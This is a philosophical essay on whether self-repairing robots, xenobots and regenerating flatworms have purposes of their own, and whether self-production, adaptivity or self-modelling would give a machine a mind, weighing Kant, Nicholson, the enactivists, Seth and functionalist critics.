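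In *Kant's Critique of Judgement* (first published in German in 1790), the philosopher Immanuel Kant compares a watch with a tree. In a watch, each wheel is there for the sake of the others, but no wheel makes another wheel. He infers that a watch cannot replace a lost part, add one that was missing from the start or repair itself when it goes wrong. A tree produces its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive, so stripping them off repeatedly kills it. The tree also converts the matter it absorbs into its own material. Kant calls such a thing a natural purpose, which he provisionally defines as something that is "both cause and effect of itself".

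### A watch that mends itself

Suppose a watchmaker adds a mechanical arm and spare wheels to a watch so that it can replace a broken wheel. The watch can now do something Kant said watches cannot do, but it would probably not satisfy him. He attributes a watch's inability to repair itself to the more basic fact that its parts do not produce one another, and that is still true of this watch because its spare wheels come from a workshop.

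A more ambitious watchmaker could add a lathe that cuts brass into wheels and into new parts for the arm and the lathe itself. The parts would then produce one another, as Kant requires. But the lathe follows a drawing that the watchmaker made. For Kant, a thing is a product of art if a concept in the mind of an outside rational being causes its form. On a strict reading, no watch could meet Kant's requirements, however well it made and repaired itself.

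On this reading, if chemists built a bacterium by copying a natural one molecule for molecule, the copy would be an artefact and the original a natural purpose, which is awkward because the two would live in exactly the same way. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms ≠ Machines*, distinguishes sharply between organisms and machines but does not base the distinction on origin. He argues that an engineered system that produced, maintained and regenerated itself would act on its own behalf. Kant was also more cautious than his tree example suggests. He thought that people cannot make sense of organisms without the idea of purpose, but he did not claim to know that purposes are at work in nature.

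### Where each machine keeps its target

One way to locate a target is to ask what someone would have to change to make the same process end somewhere else.

| Machine | What it returns to | What to change for a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Cully's walker | A fast gait, without a repaired body | The measure of success in its program |
| Rubenstein's Kilobots | A starfish or another outline | The picture stored in each robot |
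| Mordvintsev's lizard | The picture used in training | The trained weights of the network |
| Healing gripper | The shape in which people cast it | The mould, or how someone lines up the pieces |
| Truss Link tetrahedron | The shape the operator wants | The operator's intention |
| Self-forming xenobot | A ball with cilia on the outside | The cells or their surroundings |

The gripper does the least to determine its own target form. Its polymer bonds wherever two cut faces meet, so if someone rejoins a cut finger at an angle, it heals at that angle. The polymer restores the connection, but the person who lines up the halves determines the rest of the shape.

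The self-forming xenobots become balls because of the way embryonic frog cells stick together and pull on one another, a behavior with a long evolutionary history, and not because anyone chose that shape. In the carved xenobots of 2020, the cells' tendency to fill in notches could even conflict with the design, because the behavior that closes a wound would also fill a notch the designer wanted.

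### The case for derived purpose

Teleology is the explanation of things by their purposes. A system has intrinsic teleology if its purposes arise from its own organization, and derived teleology if a maker or user gives it its purposes. The argument that machine repair has only derived teleology goes like this:

1. A change to a body counts as damage only in relation to a target.
2. A machine's maker or user sets that target.
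3. Another target would suit the machine equally well.
4. The repair therefore serves the maker's or user's purpose and not the machine's own.

Nicholson supports the argument by asking who benefits. An elephant's heart pumps blood to benefit the elephant, whereas the pump in an air conditioner circulates fluid to benefit the owner (he takes the example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin). People call a machine defective when it does not do what they expect. An organism has to meet its own standards, because it ceases to exist if it stops meeting them.

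The behaviour of a machine may not reveal this difference. In the 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, which had four connected units with 25 settings each. When something upset its balance, it tried other settings until it was stable again, out of a possible

25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

An animal that tried one remedy after another would be trying to survive. The homeostat, by contrast, goes through its combinations only because "that is what Ashby wanted of it", according to a 1957 comment by Cossa that Nicholson quotes. Cully's walker similarly tries gaits until one is fast enough. If an engineer reversed the sign of the speed measure, the program would search just as persistently for the slowest gait.

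Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They call a system autonomous if its processes sustain one another and would tend to run down if separated. If a designer fully specifies what a system is, and it cannot regenerate itself, it can only follow the laws in its design, however adaptive or lifelike its behaviour. They do not rule out artificial autonomy, since a designer could set up suitable materials and conditions and let the system form itself. They also leave open whether an autonomous system would have to be built like a living cell, because they think patterns of behaviour, and even social interactions, could sustain themselves in the required way.

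Some of Nicholson's supporting claims are weaker than the argument itself. He writes that an outside agent has to decide when a machine's parts need repair and then carry it out. Mathews's robots detected and replaced a failed unit without an outside agent, although people wrote the rules. Nicholson also claims that organisms, unlike machines, cannot be switched off without losing their structure. Dry seeds and dried tardigrades (tiny animals that can survive for years without water) are close to counterexamples. These cases show that doing one's own repairs, or needing to run all the time, is not enough to separate organisms from machines, but they don't show that the robots have purposes of their own.

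### Natural selection also hands out targets

A frog did not choose to have four legs, so if getting a form from outside makes a purpose derived, animals' purposes may be derived too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued this in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). He imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and builds a robot to protect their hibernating body until then. The robot must find energy and avoid danger for centuries, and it will form plans its designer never thought of, but its purposes still derive from the designer's wish to survive. Dennett then borrows Richard Dawkins's description of animals as survival machines for their genes. On this view, human purposes are real even though they are as derived as the robot's.

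Ruth Millikan (1984), in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, bases purpose on history, so no animal or engineer has to set the target. Roughly, a trait's proper function is whatever earlier instances of the trait did that explains why it was passed on. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. A heart that has stopped still has that function, which is why it counts as a failed heart.

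A defender of intrinsic purpose can answer that natural selection has no goals. The builder of Dennett's robot had a goal before the robot existed, whereas no one had a goal for the frog before it evolved. This difference is real, but it does not clearly show that all the frog's purposes are directed at its own survival. Pacific salmon, for example, usually die after spawning, a process that helps to kill them. Nicholson replies that reproduction also serves self-maintenance, because parent and offspring are two instances of the same organization. But then it is the line of descent that maintains itself, not the individual fish, which brings his view closer to Millikan's. Woodford identifies a similar central question in the wider debate, which is whether reproduction should count as an organism's ultimate aim.

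### Targets that nobody drew

Designers can choose a target form directly, as they did with the Kilobots' outline, or indirectly. For Horibe's simulated soft robots, they chose only to score the distance walked, and an evolutionary search produced a biped and a tripod.

This only partly weakens the second step of the argument. People decided that the robots should walk and, after cutting the bodies, that the new networks should restore the original shapes. The regrown tripod was almost completely repaired when judged by shape, but more than half the damage remained when judged by walking, the standard that had produced it, and nothing in the tripod favours one standard over the other.

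Di Paolo and Iizuka describe evolutionary robotics as a way for designers to constrain the result less and less directly. In one of their simulations, an agent's preferences depend on its own internal stability, because a loss of stability causes its neural connections to change. They think such work may be the surest route to autonomy, but say neither of the models they present is close to being autonomous.

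To remove the designer's score entirely, engineers would have to let robots build copies of themselves, perhaps from scrap, and let those that failed to maintain themselves disappear. People would have chosen the starting conditions, but they would no longer decide what counted as success. The remaining robots would exist, much as frogs do, because they and their ancestors had maintained themselves and reproduced. Cully's gaits evolved too, but the program kept each one in the map based on how its speed compared with that of others, and a slow gait could have survived if the engineers had written a different rule.

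In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), Josh Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin object to the whole contrast. They argue that critics are thinking of older machines, which were predictable and assembled from passive parts. Machine learning and bioengineering now produce machines without these features, and Bongard and Levin expect the sharp boundary between evolved and designed systems to disappear. Xenobots support their view, since all of them consist of living cells and a computer designed the shapes of some.

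Their objection works well against some of the differences on Nicholson's list, such as the claim that a machine's parts keep the same properties whether or not they are in the machine. Frog cells, for example, change their gene activity when they form a xenobot. The objection is weaker against the argument about who benefits, because an unpredictable machine can still serve only its owner. Both sides accept that something people build could have purposes of its own, and they disagree mainly about whether a clear line would separate such a thing from a machine.

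### Function without a designer or a history

In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) try to ground purpose in what a system is doing now. A part has a function if it helps maintain the system's organization, the organization helps produce and maintain the part, and the system contains different parts that contribute in different ways. A heart qualifies because it circulates the blood that keeps the body alive, and the living body maintains the heart. A beating heart also makes noise, but this is not a function because the noise does not help keep the body alive.

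The standard for damage then comes from the body's dependence on the heart. If the heart stops, everything that maintains it stops too. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes this as a departure from Kant, because it treats intrinsic purpose as something physical causes can produce in living systems.

By this standard, the motors of Cully's walker have no intrinsic function. They move the legs, but walking doesn't maintain the motors. A robot that walked to a charger would have a small loop, since walking would get it the energy for more walking. But the charge would power the motors without repairing or replacing them.

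It is harder to say when a part is malfunctioning. A weak heart may pump well enough to keep a patient alive in bed, so it still contributes to the body's maintenance. According to Barandiaran, the leading version of the account handles such cases with two levels of norms. On this version, a malfunctioning part does its basic job but fails to respond properly to regulation, such as a heart that cannot speed up when the patient climbs stairs. Barandiaran considers this needlessly complicated, says it leaves out some standard examples of malfunction, and proposes an alternative based on the limits within which a system can survive.

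García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, has three more general objections:

- **A set of parts that support one another may not be an individual.** He thinks that something further has to unify them and resist their falling apart.
- **Purpose requires a beneficiary.** Mossio and colleagues explain how a system keeps going, but not why its activity is for the good of anyone or anything.
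- **A necessary condition is not a purpose.** Hearts are necessary for heart attacks, but causing heart attacks is not what they are for.

The example of heart attacks does not count against Mossio and colleagues, because a heart attack does not help maintain the body. The objection about benefit is harder to answer. If benefiting a system just means helping it continue, they have already described the beneficiary. If it means more than that, the rest needs explaining, and García-Valdecasas has to explain it too. He considers the objection that his own theory simply assumes benefit, and replies that any theory of purpose has to account for benefit.

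His preferred theory, teleodynamics, comes from Terrence Deacon. Deacon's imaginary molecular system, the autogen, is the easiest way to understand it. A few catalyst molecules speed up one another's production, and a by-product of their reactions assembles into a shell. On their own, the reactions would use up their raw materials, and the shell would stop growing once its building blocks ran out. Together, each process limits the other. The shell closes around the catalysts and stops the reactions before the materials outside are gone. If the shell breaks, the reactions restart and produce more shell.

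This would be repair without a stored record of the target form. The shell closes because of the shape of its molecules and the supply of catalysts. Until something breaks it, the closed autogen may also be completely inert, like a robot on a shelf. García-Valdecasas says that the unifying element is a constraint on the other constraints. It is not obvious how this differs from two processes that keep each other within limits, which is close to what Mossio and colleagues already describe. He acknowledges that the difference may look merely verbal at first.

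The organizational account also does not explain why an animal that can survive in several forms should regrow one of them in particular. It explains why a body has to stay within the limits of survival, but many forms may lie within those limits. For example, a brittle star with three arms can escape a predator and feed, so its organization continues.

### Swapping the target

One way to test the third step of the argument, that another target would suit a machine equally well, is to change only the target and see what happens.

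Suppose a swarm of 1,000 Kilobots has formed a star, someone replaces the picture of the star stored in every robot with a picture of a wrench, and 600 of the robots happen to stand inside the wrench's outline. The other 400 are now in the wrong place, although none of them has moved or broken. If the robots start again from a packed group, they will build the wrench with the same motors, messages and rules that they used for the star. Only the person who changed the picture has any reason to prefer one shape to the other.

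Biologists have done something similar with flatworms. A piece cut from the trunk of a planarian, a small freshwater flatworm, can regrow into a whole worm, normally with a head at the front and a tail at the back. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), who worked in Levin's laboratory, briefly exposed such pieces to octanol, a chemical that blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrically charged particles. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. The rest grew into worms that looked normal.

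The researchers then cut the normal-looking worms again, this time in plain water, and about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads. For example, if 100 treated pieces produced 25 two-headed worms and 75 normal-looking ones, cutting one trunk piece from each of the 75 would produce about 19 more. If the octanol had failed to affect the normal-looking worms, the second cut should have produced no two-headed worms. The treatment had therefore changed how these worms would regrow, even though they looked normal.

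The worms differed in the pattern of voltages across their cell membranes. The team had not altered the genes, and after they reversed the electrical change, pieces cut from the worms regrew normally. Earlier work from the same laboratory had found that two-headed worms kept producing two-headed worms when cut again in plain water.

In both the swarm and the flatworm, changing one part of the system altered the form it returned to, while the building machinery stayed much the same. This is a problem for the third step. If being able to return to a different form made a repair's purpose derived, the purpose of the flatworm's repair would be derived as well. The flatworm case also shows that a person can choose an organism's target without turning the organism into a tool. Nicholson says something similar about farm animals. People add functions to them by breeding and using them for human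 ends, but the animals still maintain themselves.

The comparison is looser in other respects. A Kilobot can store any outline that fits in its memory, whereas the known alternative forms for a flatworm are few and all made of flatworm parts. The voltages may also act as a switch between two ways of growing rather than as a picture of the body. In that case the flatworm is more like Slavkov's swarm, where no robot stores a shape and changing the numbers in the chemical equations changes the number of arms. The published results fit either interpretation.

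Some changes also wear off. In 2015, Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues, also in Levin's laboratory, treated another species of flatworm with octanol, and the worms regrew heads shaped like those of other species. Within several weeks, the heads remodelled into the normal shape. The electrical treatment had changed the head that first grew back, but something else in the worm, perhaps its genes, restored the old form. A Kilobot has no earlier target shape to return to unless someone stores one.

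Theories of purpose also disagree about whether the two-headed worm is defective. On Millikan's view it is, assuming that regrowth spread among its ancestors because it produced a single head and a tail. Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot, whom Woodford discusses, base purpose on the typical life cycle of a species, so they would presumably call the worm defective too. On the organizational account, it is not defective as long as it keeps itself alive. The worm would not have surprised Kant, who mentions that when something hinders a plant's growth, its parts may develop in a new way to preserve what exists, and so produce "an anomalous creature". Comparing how long one- and two-headed worms live, and how well they feed and reproduce outside a laboratory, would show whether both targets suit the worm equally well.

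A harmful target separates the two cases more clearly than a harmless one. If someone could make a flatworm regrow without a mouth, it would live on its own tissue for a time and then starve, and the cells that carried out the repair would die with it. If the Kilobots were given a picture that spread them more than ten centimetres apart, they would be out of messaging range and could no longer coordinate. But each robot would still work, and someone could gather them up and load the star again. Schwitzgebel's robot is an intermediate case because it needs power to hold its modules together. Given a target form without solar panels, it would run out of power and collapse, but a person could put it back together with the panels on.

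## Deciding whether self-production would bring a mind with it

Regrowing without a mouth would be bad for the flatworm itself, and enactivists draw a conclusion about minds from cases like this. Their argument has five steps:

1. A mind requires sense-making, in which events count as good or bad for the system that meets them.
2. Sense-making requires a self for which events can be good or bad.
3. Only a self-producing system is a self of this kind.
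4. No robot without living cells produces itself.
5. So no such robot has a mind.

The fourth step holds for all the machines described so far. In the argument, self-production is necessary for a mind, but Thompson argues that it is enough for a minimal one. On his account, self-production creates a self, a self has a world of things that matter to it, and dealing with that world is already cognition.

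### Does something have to matter to a mind?

The first step is more plausible for feeling than for intelligence. The neuroscientist Seth points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that intelligence is broadly about doing things, so a good enough simulation of it may be the real thing. A computer really does play chess, but feeling may be more like a rainstorm, which a computer can simulate without getting anything wet. Someone could therefore accept that a chess program is intelligent even though nothing matters to it, and apply the first step only to minds that feel.

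A mind can also value something above its own survival, as a person on hunger strike does. Enactivists can reply that such values develop in a body that already had a stake in staying alive. On this view, values originate in the need to survive, but something can matter to a mind without helping it survive. This leaves open whether a robot's values could have a different origin.

The second step is hard to deny, but it is not clear what it rules out. When people say rust is bad for a car, they usually mean it is bad for the owner. The third step depends on explaining why a bacterium is different.

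### From self-production to a point of view

In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) base their explanation on Jonas's account of metabolism. An organism constantly replaces its matter while keeping its form, so it is partly independent of the matter it contains at any moment. But it always needs more matter and dies without it. They conclude that even the simplest organism is concerned with continuing to exist, and so has a perspective from which things attract or repel it. They distinguish the organism's environment, the physical impacts on it, from its world, the environment as evaluated from that perspective.

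The doubtful inference is from needing something to having a point of view on it. A candle flame also exchanges matter, roughly keeps its form and goes out without oxygen. Weber and Varela can exclude the flame because it does not produce a boundary, but then they need to explain why producing a boundary would create a point of view. They concede that one can describe the whole loop of metabolism and membrane from outside, as most biochemists do, but reply that this does not rule out a point of view.

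Their positive evidence is that people know what purpose is from their own wish to go on living, and recognize it when they see bacteria swim away from a harmful chemical. As Jonas put it, "life can only be known by life". Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward have criticized this reasoning as anthropomorphism. The reasoning is especially unreliable for robots, since Yim's walker also seems to be struggling to survive when its pieces find each other after a kick.

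Varela himself took a long time to accept that living systems have purposes. He and Maturana had called them purposeless, and in June 1999 he told Thompson that he was "still quite suspicious" of appeals to purpose, but by December he had changed his mind. Thompson reconciles the two views by saying that purpose isn't part of the self-producing organization and appears only when an actual organism deals with its surroundings.

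### The cliff

Ezequiel Di Paolo accepts much of this but thinks self-production provides too weak a norm. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), he uses the example of a cliff. Someone one step from the edge is just as alive as someone a hundred metres back. A self-producing system either still produces itself or has stopped, so the only norm it provides is to stay alive, which does not make any living state better than another.

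Di Paolo therefore adds adaptivity. An adaptive system regulates itself before it crosses the limits of its viability. It has to respond differently to changes that move it toward a limit and changes that move it away from one, and turn the first kind into the second.

In an invented example, three cells die if their store of sugar runs out.

| Cell | Sugar left | Change per minute | Time until it runs out |
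|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 units | −8 | 5 minutes |
| B | 20 units | +1 | Not running out |
| C | 90 units | −1 | 90 minutes |

All three cells are producing themselves, so by the norm of self-production they are doing equally well. Cell A is in the most danger, although cell B has less sugar. If A were adaptive, something in it would respond to its falling sugar, perhaps by making it swim elsewhere or use less.

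Michel Bitbol and Pier Luigi Luisi reached a similar conclusion from chemistry in *Autopoiesis With or Without Cognition* (2004). They considered the simplest kind of self-production, in which a vesicle, a tiny bubble with a wall of fatty molecules, takes in a raw material and turns it into more wall. A microbe, by contrast, has a whole metabolism for exchanging material with its surroundings, and can change it to deal with an unfamiliar molecule. Bitbol and Luisi count that exchange as the lowest level of cognition and think the vesicle falls short of it. They conclude that autopoiesis is necessary for life but not sufficient. If so, the first machine to produce itself might not be alive or have a mind.

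This is a serious problem for Thompson's argument as he stated it in 2004, because a self that cannot tell better from worse has hardly any world to make sense of. Adding adaptivity makes the argument stronger, and Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese defend this version in *Where There is Life There is Mind* (2017). They base strong continuity on both autopoiesis and adaptivity, and argue only for a basic kind of mind that does not represent the world as being one way or another.

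### Which repairs look adaptive

In *Adaptivity*, Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) define adaptivity as a system's capacity to compensate, by internal mechanisms, for changes that endanger its identity. They say a robot guided from outside, such as a teleoperated one, is never truly adaptive, because the adaptivity lies in its operator. By this standard, the Truss Links' recovery from a fall does not count as adaptive, because an operator directed it.

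Barandiaran and Moreno say that an adaptive system also needs a partly separate mechanism that can switch between alternatives. Many robots have such a mechanism. The table adds Di Paolo's two requirements and, for comparison, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger.

| Machine | Does it act before it fails? | Does it register degrees of better and worse? | What happens if it does nothing? |
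|---|---|---|---|
| Cully's walker | No, it acts after its speed drops | Yes, it compares speeds | It walks badly |
| Nebraska muscle | No, it usually needs a puncture | No, two lines connect or they don't | It leaks until someone seals it |
| Truss Link with a low battery | Yes, it lets go while it still has power | No, it has one voltage threshold | It stops and stays attached |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes, it returns before its battery is empty | Yes, it measures its charge | It stops until someone charges it |
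| Xenobot | Unknown, it closes a cut afterwards | Unknown | Its cells may die |

The vacuum cleaner best meets Di Paolo's two requirements, which shows how easily an engineer can satisfy them. But it does nothing to maintain the machinery that measures its charge, and an empty battery does not destroy it. Its battery limit matters because a designer wants clean floors. For an enactivist, therefore, adaptivity counts only in a system whose own existence is at stake.

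A xenobot's cells have something at stake, but closing a wound after a cut is not evidence of adaptivity. A better test would be to put xenobots in water that gradually becomes more harmful and see whether they leave or change their activity before they are damaged. If they did, researchers would still have to find out whether the whole body was regulating itself or each cell was reacting separately.

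That distinction matters to Weber and Varela, who do not think that a many-celled animal is a self-producing unit in the way a cell is. They think such an animal makes sense of its world through its nervous system. An ordinary xenobot has no nervous system, so on their view each of its cells could have a minimal perspective even if the xenobot as a whole had none. Neurobots, which have nerve cells, are a more promising case, but researchers have not shown that those cells control how neurobots swim.

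### Consciousness as a property of living things

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. The philosopher John Searle introduced the name for a somewhat different view. Strong continuity is about mind in a broader sense than consciousness. Thompson, for example, thinks bacteria have cognition but doubts that they are conscious, partly because being conscious of something seems to require the ability to form intentions about it.

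Seth argues, in part, that brains do not divide into software and hardware. A neuron has to keep itself alive while it signals, and some apparently spontaneous firing may help prevent damaging chemicals from building up. If the signals depend on this upkeep, a computer that copied only the signals might leave out something important.

He also has a positive argument, which starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the errors. Some predictions are about what is there. Others help control the body, for example by keeping its temperature within limits, and Seth links these to emotion, in which things feel good or bad. The free energy principle extends this idea to single cells. Free energy here is a quantity *F* that is never lower than the surprise of a signal *s*:

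*F* ≥ −ln *p*(*s*),

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of the signal under the system's model. A signal with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. By keeping *F* low, a system keeps its surprise low too, and so tends to stay in the states typical of it. Seth suggests that the same process may underlie perception and a cell's production of itself.

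The mathematics does not by itself connect consciousness to life, since a thermostat also keeps a room close to an expected temperature. Kirchhoff and Froese warn that some versions of the principle would imply that minds are nearly everywhere, so they add autopoiesis and adaptivity. Seth acknowledges that the principle's larger claims are disputed, and he leaves open what distinguishes conscious living things from other living things.

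Commentators on Seth's article disagree about which parts of his argument to keep. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the defence of biological naturalism but thinks that relying on such an ambitious form of predictive processing is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Kleiner's objection seems right about prediction and regulation but less clearly right about self-production, which engineers have yet to achieve without cells.

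Both sides of the debate cite xenobots and anthrobots. Seth mentions them to show how much living material can do, but adds that they have no direct connection to consciousness yet. *Diverse Intelligence*, another response to his article, uses hybrids of evolved and engineered material to argue that nobody can convincingly limit what consciousness could be made of. Seth sets a fairly loose limit. He does not insist on carbon, but thinks artificial consciousness would require machines that are "in some relevant sense alive".

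### Why functionalists are not persuaded

Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of what it does, such as how pain leads to avoidance and learning, not because of what it is made of. Schwitzgebel doesn't see why consciousness should require self-production. He adds that autopoiesis is a functional concept, so even if consciousness did require it, a machine could meet that requirement. He offers a robot that orders its own parts as an example.

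He even suggests that one could make a case for his desktop computer, which draws power, checks itself for errors, blocks viruses, and sometimes prompts him to install new hardware. But a leaking roof also prompts its owner to replace the tiles. If prompting someone else to do the work is enough, the third step of the argument excludes almost nothing.

In a comment under the post, a reader suggests a subtler defence of Seth. A self-producing system of type A makes more of type A. If engineers copied its organization in another material, the copy would have to make more of its own material, so it would not be doing quite the same thing. The reader points out that most functionalists could accept this. The copy might be conscious in a very different way from a human, as a bat perhaps is.

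Experiments on memory give some reason to doubt that consciousness depends on constant self-production. In the 1960s, Bernard Agranoff and colleagues injected goldfish with puromycin, a drug that blocks protein production. The fish could still learn to avoid an electric shock, but days later they had forgotten. An animal can therefore perceive and learn for a while even when it makes far fewer new parts. An enactivist can answer that the rest of the fish's metabolism continued. But if metabolism matters because it supplies energy from minute to minute, robots need energy too, and if it matters because it maintains the brain over the long term, a functionalist will ask why a workshop could not do that maintenance.

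### Robots that can be hurt

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose a middle way, which is to build robots that have to keep their own bodies within safe limits. Damasio, a neuroscientist, regards feelings as the mental expression of how well the body is doing. He and Man would start by making the robot vulnerable, whereas engineers usually protect it with a tougher shell. Its soft body would be full of sensors that register strain and damage in detail, and a learning program would connect those signals with what the robot sees and hears. They expect such a robot to have an equivalent of feeling and to cope better in unfamiliar surroundings.

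Parts of this already exist. The Nebraska muscle can locate a puncture, and the droplets in its skin respond to pressure as well as to cuts. Man and Damasio do not require the robot to make its own parts, so they propose adaptivity without self-production. If such a robot turned out to feel something, that would cast doubt on the third step of the enactivist argument.

However, a robot can be easy to damage without minding the damage. An engineer could reverse the sign of the damage signal, just as one could reverse the measure of speed in Cully's walker, and the robot would then seek out sharp objects. Man and Damasio could reply that this robot would soon fall apart, so one sign is better than the other whatever the engineer chooses. That explains why robots that avoid damage would last longer, but it doesn't show that damage feels bad to them.

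In his January 2026 essay, summarized on Noema's *Anil Seth* page, Seth calls it a bad idea to create conscious AI, or even AI that seems conscious.

### Is a self-model a kind of self-awareness?

Hod Lipson claims that self-modelling is a primitive form of self-awareness, and his claim does not depend on self-production. He thinks self-awareness comes in degrees, and that a robot has a small degree of it if it can predict what its own body will do. People who lose an arm often still feel it, which suggests that the body a person experiences depends on a model in the brain. A robot that keeps commanding a missing leg makes a similar mistake. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger goes further, holding that there are no selves, only self-models in the brain.

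One objection is that a robot can model a body without modeling it as its own. Chen's network could have learned the shape of the arm on the next bench just as well, given that arm's joint angles and camera images. Lipson could answer that the robot's commands move only one of the two arms. That distinguishes its arm from the other, but a factory's control computer can also learn which crane it moves, and few people would call the computer self-aware for that reason.

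Following phenomenology, the study of experience from the inside, Thompson distinguishes the body as a material thing from the body as someone lives and feels it. A robot's self-model describes the material body. The model may be accurate to one per cent of the workspace, as Chen's was, without the robot feeling anything. Thompson also thinks that a first-person perspective requires a self-awareness that comes before reflection on oneself, so adding detail to the model would not give the robot that perspective.

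Seth's two kinds of prediction suggest a more practical objection. Bongard's walker and Chen's arm use their self-models to find out what shape they are, but the models don't represent how well the body is doing. A robot that predicted its own temperature, charge and wear, and acted to keep them within limits, would have a self-model closer to the ones Seth connects with emotion. Man and Damasio's robots would need such a model. Lipson's approach and theirs could therefore lead to the same kind of robot, although neither would satisfy someone who insists that a mind requires self-production.

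### Results that could change someone's mind

On the view of Thompson, Kirchhoff and Froese, a machine without living cells would have at least a minimal mind if it made its own working parts and boundary, and changed its behaviour before it reached the limits of its survival. It would not need to do much else. Thompson would probably still not call it conscious. Better healing polymers or faster gait searches would not persuade them that a machine had a mind, because neither makes the machine any more responsible for its own existence.

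Seth would have reason to consider the same machine a serious candidate for consciousness, especially if it combined many signals from its body and surroundings to decide what to do. Intelligent behavior alone should not persuade him, since he accepts that machines can be intelligent without being conscious.

A functionalist would learn little about minds from self-production by itself. How a robot uses information would be more relevant, for example whether a damage signal affects its memory, plans and choices together or only triggers a repair. The same evidence would interest Lipson, who sees the next step as a model that covers more of the robot than its shape.

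Man and Damasio's proposal is the easiest to test, though only in part. Researchers could give the same learning program to two robots, one with a soft, easily damaged body and the other with a tough one, and then move both to unfamiliar places. If the soft robot learned to protect itself and coped better there, vulnerability would have proved useful. Researchers would still not know whether that robot felt anything, because a program without feelings might produce the same behaviour.
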